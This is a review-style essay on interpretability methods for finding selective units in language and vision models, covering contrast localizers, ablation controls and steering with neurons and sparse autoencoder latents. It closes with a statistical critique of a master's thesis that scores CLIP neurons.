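Much of the recent work on language models borrows the *localizer* from brain imaging. A localizer is a pair of conditions, only one of which engages the ability being studied, and the units with the largest difference in response count as selective. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used a localizer to find language-selective units in 18 models, and removing those units impaired the models on language tasks. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues applied the same approach to 67 kinds of grammatical pattern. For each pattern, they compared activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a *t*-test and kept the top 1% of units. These units contributed causally to performance in all seven models.

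The method has worked poorly for reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also take images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. To find units for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe), they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with the effect of removing random units or the least active ones.

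Removing the selected units did not reliably reduce performance more than either control did on any benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units reduced performance significantly more than removing the selected units. Removing the units chosen with arithmetic also reduced theory-of-mind performance more than removing the units chosen with false-belief stories.

This is strong evidence against that localizer, but it may have failed largely because it used so few stories. Ranking the units always produces a top 1%, even if none of them is selective. With ten stories in each group, about 1% of units with no preference will have a *t* value above 2.55 by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 units of the kind that Jamaa and colleagues ranked, so chance alone could make about 1,300 of them look selective, as many as were removed. Jamaa and colleagues call for broader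 sets of stories and problems.

A successful localizer can also mislead. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that setting units to zero can push a model's activations outside their normal range and harm it for reasons unrelated to what the units represent. On this view, the apparent language network might consist of a few outlier units whose removal would harm almost anything the model does. Removing a random 1% of units is a poor control because that sample has only a 1% chance of including any given outlier. A better control is to check that the model can still do tasks unrelated to language. In image networks, by contrast, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero. The results may differ because zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit but an extreme one for some units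 in a language model.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect instead. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying the two factors given above, the difference in its activation between the two versions and the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. For each of 46 tasks, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the other version of the problem and tested the model on the remaining tasks.

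| Source of the altered neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The result is not circular, because each test used a different task from the one used to select the neurons. Zeroing the neurons and fixing them at their means gave similar results, so extreme values do not explain the effect. Some abilities of current language models therefore depend much more than others on particular sets of neurons.

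The study does not show that a response-based index would find these neurons. It also differs from the work of Jamaa and colleagues in its units, tasks and ablation method, so the choice of neurons may not fully explain the better result. A fair comparison would rank the same neurons both ways. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, did this for neurons that distinguish between languages. When they switched from a ranking based on gradients to one based on differences in activation, the asymmetry they had found between languages reversed.

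In some narrow cases, selective units do matter to the network's output. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills in number puzzles and has neurons tied to single cells of the board. On boards where two cells could each take only one digit, removing the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct digit by 0.59. The score for the other cell hardly changed. These neurons are in the final layer, where a neuron acts directly on the output and its activity is least likely to go unused.

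*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a weaker link for ten sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2, each of which responds to a particular name. The model had to choose the right one of two names, and its margin is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Removing a latent had almost no effect unless its preferred name was the right answer. In those cases the margin fell by 0.67 on average, and each latent contributed only part of it. Removing five latents together reduced the average margin over all the test sentences only from 3.71 to 3.47, and the model still answered 98.4% correctly. As with the bed unit, the overall change is small because the effect is confined to a few cases.

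### Steering with selective units

Researchers also test a unit's importance by *steering*, which means raising the unit's activation to see whether the model produces more of the feature. This is a stricter test than ablation, because a unit can be necessary for a concept without being sufficient to produce it.

In tests on 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues found that holding the neuron most selective for a concept at a high value made the output worse without bringing the concept in. Adding a direction across the whole layer worked much better. For example, a direction for Paris, calculated from sentences about the city, turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower. The single neurons may have worked poorly partly because they were badly chosen. In a representative model, their *d*′ was about 6 on the data used to pick them but about 2 on new data. For several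 concepts, *d*′ on new data was lower than that obtained with made-up concepts.

Sparse autoencoder latents are more promising for this purpose, but their responses don't reliably predict their effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent two scores. Both use a list of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction would promote most if it acted directly on the output. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The *output score* comes from increasing the latent's activation on a neutral prompt and measuring how probable the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

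They examined 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones. A latent in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Raising it enough to have an effect made the model repeat the word "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it produced fluent text about hair.

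The input score is high only when a latent responds to the same tokens that it promotes, so we can't conclude from it that selective latents rarely affect the output. A latent could respond only to words that usually come just before "hair", promote "hair", and get an input score of 0 despite being perfectly selective.

Arad and colleagues then tested whether discarding latents with low output scores improves steering. They used AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. They report two- to threefold gains over scores the AxBench team had published earlier.

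| Gemma 2 9B | Published score | Arad and colleagues, all latents | Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| Layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Their own runs without the filter scored well above the published figures. Compared with those runs, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, which is worthwhile for a test that needs one run of the model per latent. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

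Later work also found that latents chosen by their responses are often poor choices for steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) takes the 300 latents that differ most in how often they activate on task prompts and neutral ones, then discards those with almost no effect on the output. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the remaining latents in layer 20 and 46% in layer 36 did not respond at any steering strength tested. The failure rate among all 300 could be higher. Arad and colleagues, however, found the best output scores in late layers, so depth alone does not reliably predict which latents will steer.

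*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Autoencoders often split one feature among several latents, and some lower-ranked latents steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, provided they pointed in a similar direction to a classifier trained on the behaviour.

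Combining several response-based scores still doesn't show whether units affect what the network does. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) ranks the neurons of a vision-language model for each emotion by four measures, including one based on entropy, and decides how many to keep by how well they identify the emotion in new examples. This is a sound way to find neurons that carry information about fear, but only the paper's later steering experiment can test whether those neurons influence the model's judgement of danger.

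Selectivity is still relevant to intervention. The separability score gave some indication of how precisely a concept could be suppressed, though the face selectivity index was only weakly related to the damage from disabling face channels. It is reasonable to use selectivity to choose candidates, then measure the effect of each one on inputs that weren't used to choose them.

### A neuron score with a causal part

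Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, builds such a measurement into the score itself. It rates ten neurons from CLIP, the network that matches images with text, on four scales from 0 to 1:

- **Selectivity** is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is Cohen's *d* with a small correction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two bell curves of equal width, this equals the AUC.
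- **Causal impact** is the relative change in CLIP's description of an image when the neuron's activations are set to zero or doubled, rescaled to stay below 1.
- **Robustness** is how well the neuron's average response survives noise, shuffled image parts and small adversarial changes.
- **Human consistency** is how often people recognise the concept in images that activate the neuron strongly, including artificial ones generated for that purpose.

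All ten neurons had a selectivity of 0.999 or 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.00023. The average of the four scales ranged from 0.36 for a puppy neuron to 0.62 for a fire neuron. Bocini concludes that selectivity alone hides differences between neurons.

The way the thesis chose its neurons guaranteed much of this result. Bocini picked ten neurons already known to be highly selective, so they had little room to differ in selectivity. The formula also compresses the remaining differences. Any *d* above about 4.4 gives a score of at least 0.999, so a neuron with a *d* of 5 would get almost the same score as one with a *d* of 10.

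Bocini also found that the average of selectivity, causal impact and robustness predicted human consistency better than selectivity alone, with a gain in explained variance of about 0.20. But with only ten neurons, a single predictor unrelated to human consistency would explain at least that much of the variance about one time in five. The rank correlation Bocini reports, 0.33, is not significant (p = 0.35).

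The scores printed for the ten neurons don't support the finding either. In these scores, the three-part average has a correlation of −0.07 with human consistency and a rank correlation of 0.09. The neuron for Arabic script lowers the correlation most, because it has the highest three-part average and one of the lowest scores for human consistency. The thesis describes this neuron as having zero causal impact, yet lists its impact as 0.207, slightly above the average for the ten.

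The causal scale also measures only the size of a change. Removing the fire neuron could alter CLIP's description of a photograph in ways that have nothing to do with fire, and the score would be just as high. A more direct test would check whether the description moves away from the word "fire". CLIP is well suited to this test because it places images and text in the same space. Testing whether selectivity predicts causal impact also requires a sample that includes less selective neurons, and the layer has plenty among its 2,560 channels.
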